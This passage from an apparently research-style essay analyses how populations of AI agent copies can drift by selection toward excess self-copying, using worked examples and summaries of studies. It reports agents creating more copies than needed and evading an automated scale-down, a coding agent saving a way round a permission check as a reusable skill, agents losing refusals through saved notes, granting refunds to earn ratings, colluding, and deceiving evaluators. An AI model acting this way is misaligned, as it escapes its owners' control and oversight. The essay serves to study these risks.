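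The odds of H to L start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Filling places at random does not favour either type, so each cycle multiplies the odds by 1.1 on average. After *t* cycles they are 1.1ᵗ/99. The types are equally common when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which gives

*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

Now suppose an L copy does 1.0 unit of useful work per cycle and an H copy does only 0.8, because many of the follow-up tasks achieve little. The owner's total output then falls as H spreads.

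| Cycle | Copies of type H | Useful work per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 998 |
| 24 | 90 | 982 |
| 48 | 495 | 901 |
| 72 | 906 | 819 |
| 96 | 990 | 802 |

Output is 900 when each type has half the places, and it falls toward 800 as H takes over. No copy has broken a rule, the population has never exceeded its limit, and the H copies at cycle 96 do exactly what the first ten did.

The Price equation gives the same result. With two types, the covariance is the product of the share of H, the share of L, the difference in relative fitness, and the difference in useful work. In the first cycle that is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.1/1.001) × (−0.2), or about −0.0002 per copy, so the population loses 0.2 units. When each type makes up half the population, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.1/1.05) × (−0.2), and the population loses 4.8 units in one cycle. The transmission term is zero throughout.

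The example assumes perfect inheritance, but a modest copying advantage can spread only if inheritance is fairly faithful. Suppose 5% of H's successors start with L's configuration instead, perhaps because the system sometimes resets new copies to a standard version. H then levels off at 45% of the population. If at least one in eleven of its successors revert, H cannot spread at all, because the losses cancel its advantage (1.1 × 10/11 = 1.0).

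Luck also matters while H is rare. If each new generation consists of random draws from the old one, weighted by fitness, each H copy's line has a more than 80% chance of dying out. All ten lines would die out about one time in seven. An owner with many such populations should expect H to take over in most but not all of them.

With fixed capacity, H copies can spread only by displacing L copies, whereas a tumour also grows. Suppose instead that there is no limit on capacity and each copy costs the owner 0.9 units to run. An L copy then brings in a surplus of 0.1 and an H copy loses 0.1, so the owner starts with a surplus of 98. After 48 cycles there are 970 H copies alongside the 990 L copies. Total output has risen from 998 to 1,766, but the surplus has shrunk to 2, and one cycle later the owner is making a loss.

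However, selection for copying harms the owner only when the types that leave more successors are also less useful. If the follow-up tasks were so useful that H did 1.2 units of work, the same arithmetic would raise output towards 1,200.

### How quickly a population can fail a test it once passed

A 10% advantage in copying takes a while to matter, but a larger one can invalidate a safety assessment almost at once. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives an example with two types of agent, each with a fixed probability of causing an unwanted event. The probability is 1% for the common type and 51% for the rare type, which starts as 10% of the population and leaves twice as many successors. The average probability at the start is 6%, below a ceiling of 11%.

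After one generation, the rare, riskier type makes up 18% of the population and the average probability is 10.1%. After two, it makes up 31% and the average is 16.4%, well over the ceiling, although neither type's probability has changed. Over eight generations with ten opportunities in each, Cadotte calculates an expected total of 4.8 events if both types reproduce equally and 22.3 if the riskier type reproduces twice as fast.

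These numbers are illustrative, and the speed depends heavily on the assumed advantage. If the rare type left only 10% more successors, the ceiling would hold until the ninth generation. In both cases, an assessment that was correct for the starting population would have been wrong for its descendants.

### What changes when the owner assigns the copies

Suppose the owner of the 1,000 copies now assigns successors' places after each cycle in proportion to useful work, and copies can no longer add successors of their own. H does 0.8 units of useful work for every 1.0 that L does, so the ratio of H copies to L copies is multiplied by 0.8 each cycle. The original ten H copies fall to about one after ten cycles. Even if H had already taken half the places, its share would fall below 1% within 21 cycles.

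H's behaviour at work and the value of its work are unchanged, so the outcome reverses only because the rule for assigning successors is different. In the Price equation, *w* is now *z* divided by its average, so the selection term becomes the variance of useful work divided by average useful work. A variance is never negative, so selection can't lower output. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the same expression as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. The same is true of average useful work here, because the owner's new rule makes fitness proportional to useful work.

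The equation covers breeding, as some would call this, as well as natural selection. The argument depends on how completely the owner's rule replaces the copies' own. Suppose copies still open follow-up tasks, and the owner also adjusts each type's successors in proportion to measured work. H's relative fitness is then 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and it declines. But if the owner's measure captures only a quarter of H's shortfall, H appears to do 0.95 units. This weaker measure slows H's spread but doesn't stop it, because H's relative fitness is 1.1 × 0.95, or about 1.045. H reaches half the population after about 104 cycles.

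A poor measure could bring the problem back. An owner who counted completed tasks, for instance, would credit H for every needless follow-up. Harris models a related danger in which humans allocate computing power among AI lineages, but the AIs design their own descendants. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a lineage's resources, selection favours deception as well as real capability. Harris provisionally suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. This would help with deception, but obedient copies can still exploit a bad objective measure, such as the number of completed tasks, without deceiving anyone.

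An experiment with language models shows how much the copying rule can matter. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds of difficult arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. New agents, with prompts rewritten from those of the five most profitable agents, replaced any that went bankrupt.

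Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for output, where average output also fell from 309 tokens to 160. Every agent submitted an answer in every round, as its task required. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have adapted to the market on purpose.

The second market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones, but agents that wrote less also tended to get more sums wrong (the correlation between output and accuracy was 0.82). An owner who selected for low cost could therefore lose quality without intending to. Selection also eliminated most of the original diversity. By the end, a single founding lineage made up 93% of the population on average in the market that charged for output, compared with 47% in the market that fined mistakes.

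Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, in which two random agents dropped out each round and random survivors supplied the new prompts. This removes selection except for chance, so it nearly isolates the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. If the rise is real, rewriting the prompts tended to improve them, and selection for short answers was strong enough to outweigh that improvement.

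The experiment supports the claim that the copying rule can determine the outcome. It is weaker evidence about whether agents would multiply on their own, because the researchers designed the replacement scheme and no agent could start a successor. They also told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to vary each inherited prompt as it rewrote it, which probably produced more variation than an owner would normally allow.

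*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, an artificial economy in which copying also follows useful work. Agents that create value for later steps accumulate wealth, survive longer and are more likely to seed new variants. In one run, the agent that executed plans left many generations of descendants because it often took part in work that earned a reward. The planning and literature-search agents left far fewer descendants. An owner would want roughly this result, provided that the rewards credit each role correctly. If the rewards undervalued planning, the population would end up with too few planners, for the same reason that H spreads in the example.

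### When selection preserves behaviour that serves people

Two models from November 2026 concern when useful behaviour survives even though it leaves an agent with fewer successors. They share two of their three authors, but the humans have quite different roles in them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider AI instances that can either put all their resources into replication or spend some on a service to humans. They call the service "aligned" behaviour and the alternative "self-directed", and these labels refer only to what an instance does, not to its inner aims. Alignment costs a fraction *c* of the successors an instance could have had. Humans can return a reward worth a fraction *B*, but they make mistakes. An aligned instance receives the reward with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If a self-directed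 instance without rewards would leave *m* successors, the averages in a normal cycle are

aligned: *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*)

self-directed: *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives *m*((2*s* − 1)*B* − *c*). With *r* standing for 2*s* − 1, selection favours full alignment when

*rB* ≥ *c*

The reward must outweigh the disadvantage of aligned behaviour, even after subtracting rewards that go to the wrong instances. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the reward in place of relatedness. In their version, alignment is advantageous when the reward reaches other instances that behave the same way.

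If humans reward instances at random, *s* is one half and *r* is zero, so no reward is large enough to help. Benefits that every lineage shares don't help either, because self-directed instances receive them without giving anything up.

The condition also gives the smallest reward that would keep type L in the 1,000-copy example. L leaves 1.0 successor where H leaves 1.1, a gap of about 9% of H's successors. An owner who always recognised L would have to give it a reward at least as large as that gap. An owner who was right 80% of the time would need a reward equal to 15% of H's successors, and one who was right only 55% of the time would need 91%. Telling the types apart more accurately therefore helps L much more than raising the reward.

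Some alignment can survive even when the reward is too small. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they may all fail together, and humans may choose to restore the helpful lineages first. Alignment then improves a lineage's chance of surviving a shared failure. If restoration is the only reward, however, selection cannot favour an aligned share above *p*/*c*, where *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle. With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, at most a fifth of the lineage's behaviour would be aligned. Selection would not sustain even that share if lineages could restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can.

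Lo and Zhao assume that humans control valuable resources and can recognise aligned behaviour better than chance, but they allow that humans may stop checking. Checking takes effort and its benefits may go to everyone, so people can do better by leaving it to others, and eventually nobody may check. A single owner should have less trouble with this because they receive the full benefit. The problem could return in a large organisation if each team has to check its own agents but all teams draw on the same capacity.

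If the checking stops, alignment can decline quickly. Suppose humans no longer distinguish between the types, and a fully aligned type leaves 5% fewer successors per generation than a self-directed one. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed agents falls to about 8% of its starting value, because 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08.

In *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), all copies in a lineage must, in each generation, make the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Human judges then reward one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it leave successors.

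Suppose humans reward the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time humans reward conduct. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy is then right only 68% of the time. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, a lineage does better to take many smaller losses than to be wiped out once.

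Conduct survives in this model largely because one verdict applies to every copy. If humans judged each copy separately, with the same 80% chance of rewarding the task, a lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task, and conduct would disappear even though humans rewarded it 20% of the time. It would also disappear in an automated test environment that rewards only completed tasks. The agents' original objectives don't affect these results because, as Brennan and colleagues put it, "selection acts only on what the agent does".

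The copies that break the rule of conduct are not obedient, but the arithmetic would be the same if both ways of working were permitted. The assumptions about the humans are more restrictive. They require that verdicts are accurately observed, that copies cannot influence them, and that a copy on the wrong side of a verdict leaves no successors. Brennan and colleagues show that if a copy that breaks the rule keeps 10% of its successors instead of none, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 89%. They also acknowledge that the rewards reflect whatever judgements enter the selection process, which may not be the judgements people ought to make.

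Neither model estimates how real owners behave, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. But in both models, whether useful behaviour survives depends on how people respond to it and whether they keep responding, so good behaviour at the start is not enough.

### If obedience includes restraint

The main objection to the argument is that it defines obedience too narrowly. A sensible owner wants only as many copies as the work requires, and would say so if asked. If obedience includes respecting that wish, then type H disobeys whenever it opens a follow-up task that isn't worth a copy. A population of fully obedient copies would therefore contain no H for selection to favour.

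This is correct if obedience is defined broadly, so that a copy obeys only if it acts in line with the owner's aims, including those for the size and make-up of the population. If every copy did that accurately, successors would by definition appear only where their value to the owner justified the resources they used, so obedient copies could not run away.

So far, "obedience" has meant only following instructions and staying within permissions. Type H does both. Owners can check this kind of obedience one action at a time, since a log can show whether a copy had permission to open a task. But they can't tell from the log whether they needed the thousandth copy, because that depends on what the other 999 are doing.

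A limit on the total number of copies, such as "never run more than 1,000 copies", would not be enough to supply the instruction the owner left out. The copies in the example obey that limit throughout, and H still displaces L.

A limit on each copy can do better. If every copy must leave exactly one successor, all types have the same fitness and the selection term is zero, so H stays at about 1% apart from random variation. But copies can then no longer call in extra help when a task turns out to be large. Allowing up to two successors restores that flexibility, but it also gives an advantage again to any configuration that uses its second successor more often.

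The owner could instead write the objection into the instructions by telling each copy to start a successor only if the owner needs one. Each copy then has to judge the need, often without knowing how many others are starting successors. Some configurations will overestimate it and some will underestimate it, all in good faith. Suppose copies should leave an average of 1.0 successors each per cycle, but equal thirds of the population leave 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The population's average judgement is right at first because the errors cancel out. But the copies that overestimate the need leave more successors, so after 20 cycles they make up 86% of the population, those that underestimate it make up less than 2%, and the average judgement is biased towards too many successors.

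Better information would shrink the errors and slow the drift. To stop the drift, the owner would have to eliminate the errors, keep them from passing to successors, or base copying on something other than the copies' own estimates. Instructing the copies to show restraint does none of these things by itself, even if every copy sincerely tries to obey.

Copies that are obedient in every sense therefore cannot run away. But copies that are obedient only in the narrow sense can drift away from the owner's aims if they differ in how much permitted copying they do, pass that difference on, and gain successors for reasons other than their usefulness. The same can happen to copies that try to serve the owner's aims but misjudge them.

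Even then, an owner who notices the drift can end it, because narrowly obedient copies will accept a new copying rule, a reset to the standard configuration or an order to stop. Noticing it may be harder. In the first 24 cycles of the 1,000-copy example, type H grows ninefold while total output falls by less than 2%.

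## What varies and what is inherited among an owner's agents?

The 1,000-copy example assumed that copies differ and that successors resemble the copies they came from. Cells meet both conditions because they pass on their DNA with occasional errors, but AI models seem to have no equivalent of those errors. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are stored in a file, and computers copy files exactly. Hardware and network software correct stray errors, and a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, shows whether two copies match. If all of an owner's copies load the same file, they have the same weights, however many generations separate them. Without mutation, selection would have no differences to act on.

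This is true of the weights. Copies with the same weights still behave differently from run to run, because models usually pick each word partly at random, but those random choices do not by themselves carry over to a successor. Selection requires differences that last from one copy to the next, and agents have these mostly in the rest of their configuration.

### The four parts of a configuration

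*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent by four parts: its instructions, working context, tools and model. An orchestrator (an agent that only divides up and delegates work) chooses all four for each subtask and starts a subagent with them. The subagent works only from the instructions and context the orchestrator gave it, and returns a summary of its results and any files or error messages.

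Three of the four parts are mostly text and code, which agents can write. According to Anthropic's documentation, the parts work roughly as follows in Claude Code.

| Part | What can change during work | What a subagent receives | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The parent writes a new task message each time, and can edit the file that defines a type of subagent | The definition and the task message | The definition file |
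| Working context | It grows with every step | Usually none of the parent's conversation, but a fork receives all of it | The result, plus any notes the agent saved |
| Tools | Agents can write new scripts and skills | Most of the parent's tools, unless the definition restricts them | Saved scripts and skills |
| Model | The parent can pick another model for a subagent, but the weights stay fixed | The parent's model, unless someone sets another | The weights, including any fine-tuned versions |

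A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file, that an agent can follow in later tasks. The user guide *Claude Code Agents* describes a fork as a subagent that starts with its parent's entire history. According to another guide, *Navigating Claude Code*, ordinary subagents start blank each time, but users can turn on persistent memory for the types they run often.

These defaults are enough to create lineages. Suppose a main conversation on Anthropic's Opus model starts a reviewer on the cheaper Haiku model. Any helpers the reviewer starts also run on Haiku, unless their definitions name a different model. According to OpenAI, custom agents in Codex likewise inherit their model, skills and sandbox settings from the parent session when their definitions leave these out.

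Weights can also vary if an owner fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on particular data. A common method, LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Exact copying then helps selection, because every copy of the variant inherits the change perfectly. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, argues that owners should record where each add-on came from and how to remove it, but indicates that such records are not yet routine.

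### Passing on what a copy has learned

Agents can pass on things they learn while working. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Lamarckian propagation", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Cells mostly cannot do this. A dividing liver cell passes on chemical marks that keep its descendants liver cells, but it has no general way to record what helped it and pass that record on.

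Mutations in cells also arise regardless of whether they are useful, whereas an agent's changes usually have a purpose. Lin and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if a signal of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change. Directed changes can spread through a population quickly because useful variants don't have to arise by chance. But their direction depends on the signal. An agent that learns from customer ratings will get better at earning ratings, which may not be what its owner needs.

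Agents can inherit a habit through their working context even when they run on different models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents a simulated stock portfolio and told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but newer models barely did. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini for ten steps, with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift. Models that reason before answering resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

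These models also inherited the portfolio itself. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares GPT-4o-mini had bought. GPT-5-mini did much better once its instructions made clear that the goal covered existing shares, so some of the apparent drift was probably confusion about the task. The agents were also disobeying their instructions. A habit their instructions allowed, such as starting many helpers, could presumably pass through the same kind of history, but Menon and colleagues did not test one.

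*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence for saved skills, because its experiments erased everything except the skills between tasks. The paper tested four agents with up to six methods of learning skills, 21 combinations in all, on 25 series of 21 tasks. Each series had nine malicious tasks and nine related but harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and to save it as the standard. A later user who wants only the usual scripts also gets that one.

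So many of the experiment's tasks were malicious that it is a poor guide to how often this happens in normal use, but it does show that a skill file alone can transmit behaviour. Skill learning also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so an owner who judged it only by usefulness would often have kept it. An unsafe step can spread because it is part of a useful skill, much as a passenger mutation spreads with a successful clone.

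Agents can also reuse a skill without any record of the circumstances that once justified it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a general repair skill, which is then available in later tasks.

Saved files and forked histories pass on word for word, but traits can be lost when an agent rewrites the text that carries them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. If a copying habit disappeared at that rate, type H in the 1,000-copy example would still spread, but would level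 off at about a third of the population. Current agents probably preserve more, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the changes of style made errors more likely.

### Why some configurations get more copies

Heritable differences lead to selection only if they affect how many copies of a configuration run. Agents do not divide by themselves as cells do, so that number depends on whoever or whatever starts them.

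Often another agent chooses which agents to run. Claude chooses subagents by their written descriptions, so the wording of a description can affect how many copies a type gets. One sample description from Anthropic reads "Expert code reviewer. Use proactively after code changes." A reviewer with that description will probably run more often than an equally good one whose description covers only security problems, because the first description applies to more tasks.

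Orchestrators also differ in how many subagents they use. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems. Kimi-k2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. This is fairly direct evidence that models vary in how readily they start subagents, and that more subagents do not reliably bring more benefit. However, the test required orchestrators to delegate, so it can't show how often they would choose to.

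In two systems, an agent's past results can influence which configurations it or its successors start next. Gao and colleagues summarised earlier runs as skills, tricks and descriptions of models, then added the summaries to the orchestrator's context, which improved its performance. Ruan and colleagues had a model study an orchestrator's results and costs, then rewrite the orchestrator's instructions. On a benchmark of general tasks, this raised the success rate by about three percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

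People make similar choices when they keep the agents that seem to work and drop the rest. Anthropic recommends storing a project's subagent definitions in version control so that a team can use and improve them together, which means a popular definition can spread to many colleagues. A department could also favor some agents over others by giving more computing power to those that used up their allowance or completed the most tasks, regardless of how useful those tasks were.

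The same copying rule can have different effects on different models. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. Knowing how an owner's system picks successors is therefore not enough to predict what will spread.

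### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) shows that agents can evolve while their weights stay fixed. The experiment started with one coding agent that could edit its own code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studied records of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and built it into a new version of itself. The new version took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

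The best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The inherited changes included more precise editing tools and a routine of making several attempts and having a model choose the best. These changes also helped when the researchers switched models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The difference was entirely due to the code around the model, since both agents used the same weights.

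The experiment is closer to selective breeding than to a tumour, because the researchers set the test that determined which variants became parents. An agent's chance of selection rose with its benchmark score and fell with the number of children it already had. The agents could not edit this rule or the archive. They were required to keep the ability to edit code, which favoured those that could produce successors, but an agent could not gain extra successors by being more inclined to produce them.

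The rule affected the results considerably. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change could hold back every later version. With the archive, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents but still left descendants. The researchers found no harmful behaviour, but warned that repeated selection could amplify misalignment if the benchmark left out safety.

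Later systems have changed both the selection rule and how much agents can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides selection with a score for a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit how they modify themselves. If agents could also edit the rule for choosing parents, the owner's test would no longer be a fixed limit on what spreads.

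### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Two other studies from 2025 examined what agents learn when no outside test weeds out bad changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that alter their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and summarised the strategies that had worked. With these notes in context, it refused only 54.4% of harmful requests. When told to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had started to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

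The other channels had problems as well:

- Weights: every model tested became less safe after training on data or tasks it had generated itself, and further safety training restored only part of the loss.
- Tools: when agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and reused it in a riskier one, an average of 65.5% of cases were unsafe across eight models. In nearly half of those cases the tool itself was sound, but the agent left out checks that the new task required.
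- Workflow: after 20 rounds of optimisation for coding, a system's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow simply made three attempts and chose one, but the choosing step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, first released in October 2025, Han, Xiong and colleagues kept the weights fixed and let only the agents' history grow. Agents solved maths problems either directly, which took 0.2 units off their reward, or with a coding tool, which took off 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Direct reasoning was therefore the better choice on easy problems, but on hard ones the tool was better if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

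After five rounds of experience with easy problems, agents used the tool less on hard ones. In a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained to use the tool, usage fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%, with nearly all of the drop in the first two rounds. Both agents carried a habit that worked on easy problems over to hard ones, where it didn't work, though "tipping" is too strong a word for the change in GPT-4.1-mini.

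Han and colleagues also put eight agents in a game where each could collude or abstain. Colluders gained 20% of their capital if enough agents colluded and lost 20% if too few did, while abstainers' capital didn't change. Every agent could see the previous choices and results. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion rose over the three rounds, even among agents trained against it. When six or eight were needed, collusion usually fell, often almost to zero. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

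This kind of spread has no close parallel in ordinary cell division, because a habit reached agents that were already running. A shared history or skill library could therefore make a behaviour common without anyone starting a new copy. In the two studies' other experiments, agents changed mostly through their own experience, which corresponds to the transmission term of the Price equation. None of the agents could start successors, so the studies provide evidence of inherited change but not of selection for copying.

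### Which arrangements meet all three conditions?

Helpers that start fresh and disappear after their task mostly fail the inheritance condition, because their results survive without their working habits. An orchestrator that selects some types of helper more often can still change the mix of existing types, but new variants appear only if a person or an agent edits a helper's definition. The default settings in OpenAI's Codex documentation also prevent helpers from starting their own helpers, so each line ends after one generation.

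Helpers that inherit their parent's context can meet all three conditions, but only within a session. Claude Code allows helpers to start further helpers, down to five levels. Over five levels, a configuration that leaves 10% more successors than another would outgrow it by a factor of only 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. If one configuration started five helpers wherever another started two, the factor would be 2.5⁵, or about 98. When the session ends, the helpers disappear, along with any habits that none of them saved.

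Long-lived agents that save and share their changes can meet all three conditions, variation, inheritance and unequal copying, for as long as the owner runs them. Their notes, skills and code differ, later copies can inherit these differences, and configurations that attract more work can leave more successors. Experiments support variation and inheritance well, but the evidence for unequal copying comes mostly from systems in which researchers wrote the rule for which agents get copied. How far such agents would drift towards copying for its own sake depends on how much their own decisions, rather than an owner's test, determine how many successors they leave.

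## Have AI agents multiplied beyond what their owners needed?

The 1,000-copy example depended on agents that start more successors than their owner needs without breaking any rule. The most direct test of whether real agents do this is in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). Zhang, Yu and colleagues put agents in charge of an online service, gave them a reason to start copies of themselves, and counted the copies.

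### An overloaded service

Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and spreads programs across a group of servers. The agent had to keep its own workload healthy by watching its queue and response time. Its instructions were to "take appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy. They did not mention copying, set a number of copies or give the cost of one. The researchers then raised the reported response time from 50 to 150 milliseconds. An agent could fix this by adding two copies of itself, for a total of three running agents.

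The study measured excess in two ways:

- The Overuse Rate is the share of trials in which an agent created more copies than the task required.
- The Aggregate Overuse Count is the number of copies an agent created, added up over all trials.

Despite its name, the second measure includes copies that the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4 never overused in this test but has a count of 20, for two new copies in each of ten trials. (The paper's appendix defines the count as excess copies only, which does not fit this figure.)

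The researchers tested 18 models. They ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted each version as a separate model, for a total of 21. Each had ten trials per setting. The table shows twelve of the 21. Its last column comes from a second setting, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's copies.

| Model | Overuse Rate, overloaded service | New copies in ten trials, overloaded service | Overuse Rate, threatened service |
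| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 66 | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b, no reasoning | 100% | 44 | 70% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 43 | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning | 80% | 38 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 40% | 23 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 23 | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% | 20 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 20 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 0% | 20 | 70% |
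| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 90% |

The ability to copy was a poor predictor of excess copying. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both fixed the overload in every trial, but Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than needed, while Qwen-2.5-72b always did, averaging 6.6 new copies when two were enough.

How often a model starts too many copies is also a poor guide to how many extra copies it starts. Gemini 2.5 Flash started too many in three trials, but only one extra each time. GPT-4o started too many in only one of its ten trials, but if it started at most two copies in each of the other nine, it must have started at least 20 in that one.

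Some models, such as Llama-3.1-8b and Qwen-2.5-7b, scored low because they never managed to start a copy. Of the 21 models, only the Claude models fixed the overload every time without overusing. Even their scores of zero are uncertain, because a model that overused in a quarter of trials would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of not doing so in any of ten trials.

The agents that started too many copies followed their instructions to the letter. They had permission to start copies, their instructions set no limit, and the task counted as complete once the workload was healthy. The researchers' design also called for removing surplus copies when demand fell, but the agents' instructions didn't include that step, and an owner could easily leave it out too.

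### Why agents overshot

Judging from the command logs, some of the excess seems to have come from slow feedback. A new copy takes time to start working, so the service can still look overloaded after the agent has started enough copies. In one trial, Qwen3-8b with reasoning started a second copy and saw no improvement. It wrote in its reasoning that the copy might not be running yet or the readings might be out of date, and it checked before adding more. Without reasoning, the same model went straight to five copies.

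Other excess came from mistakes. In another trial, Qwen3-8b picked the first service in an alphabetical list instead of its own and raised it to five copies, then ten. Its own workload stayed as unhealthy as before.

Reasoning reduced overuse in four of the six comparisons between modes, by two or three trials out of ten, and made no difference in the other two. (The paper's main table swaps the two results for Qwen3-32b in the second setting, but its risk scores fit the order given here.) The effect's direction is fairly consistent, but its size is unclear with so few trials.

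The researchers also repeated the overload test with four models after telling them that they were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3-32b without reasoning still copied itself in nine trials and made too many copies in seven. The researchers write that the Claude models stopped replicating entirely, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 starting copies in every trial, though never too many.

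The agents that kept copying disobeyed the restriction, but it ruled out the intended solution to the task, so they could not easily follow both instructions. When the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and made more copies than needed in two instead of none. Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to disregard constraints when survival is at stake, but a difference of one or two trials is weak evidence for that.

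### A service under threat

In the second setting, the instructions warned that the system might scale services down if resources ran short. The agent's mission was to keep its own service continuously available. To succeed, it had to create a group of at least three copies outside the group marked for deletion.

The ranking of the models changed almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0% overuse to 90%, and Qwen-2.5-72b went from 100% to 0%. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new group of three copies, confirmed that it existed, rechecked the shrinking original group and then set up another new group. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest copy count but succeeded in only two trials.

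This setting is weaker evidence about obedient agents because an agent could succeed only by evading an attempt to reclaim resources. Even a perfect score would involve copying that the cluster's operator may not have wanted. The counts are also hard to interpret. In one log, Qwen-2.5-72b repeatedly set its original group to nine copies, yet its overuse count for the whole setting is zero.

The change in ranking also affects how to read the study's main finding, that over half of the 21 models have "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". Fourteen models overused at least once with the overloaded service, and 11 with the threatened one. The finding is defensible, because 14 models overused in at least half the trials of at least one setting. But only Qwen3-32b without reasoning reached that level in both settings.

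A copying habit can spread by selection only if it persists in the situations that successors face. In these tests the habit depended heavily on the situation, so a model that starts too many copies in one job may start few in the next.

### How far the results extend

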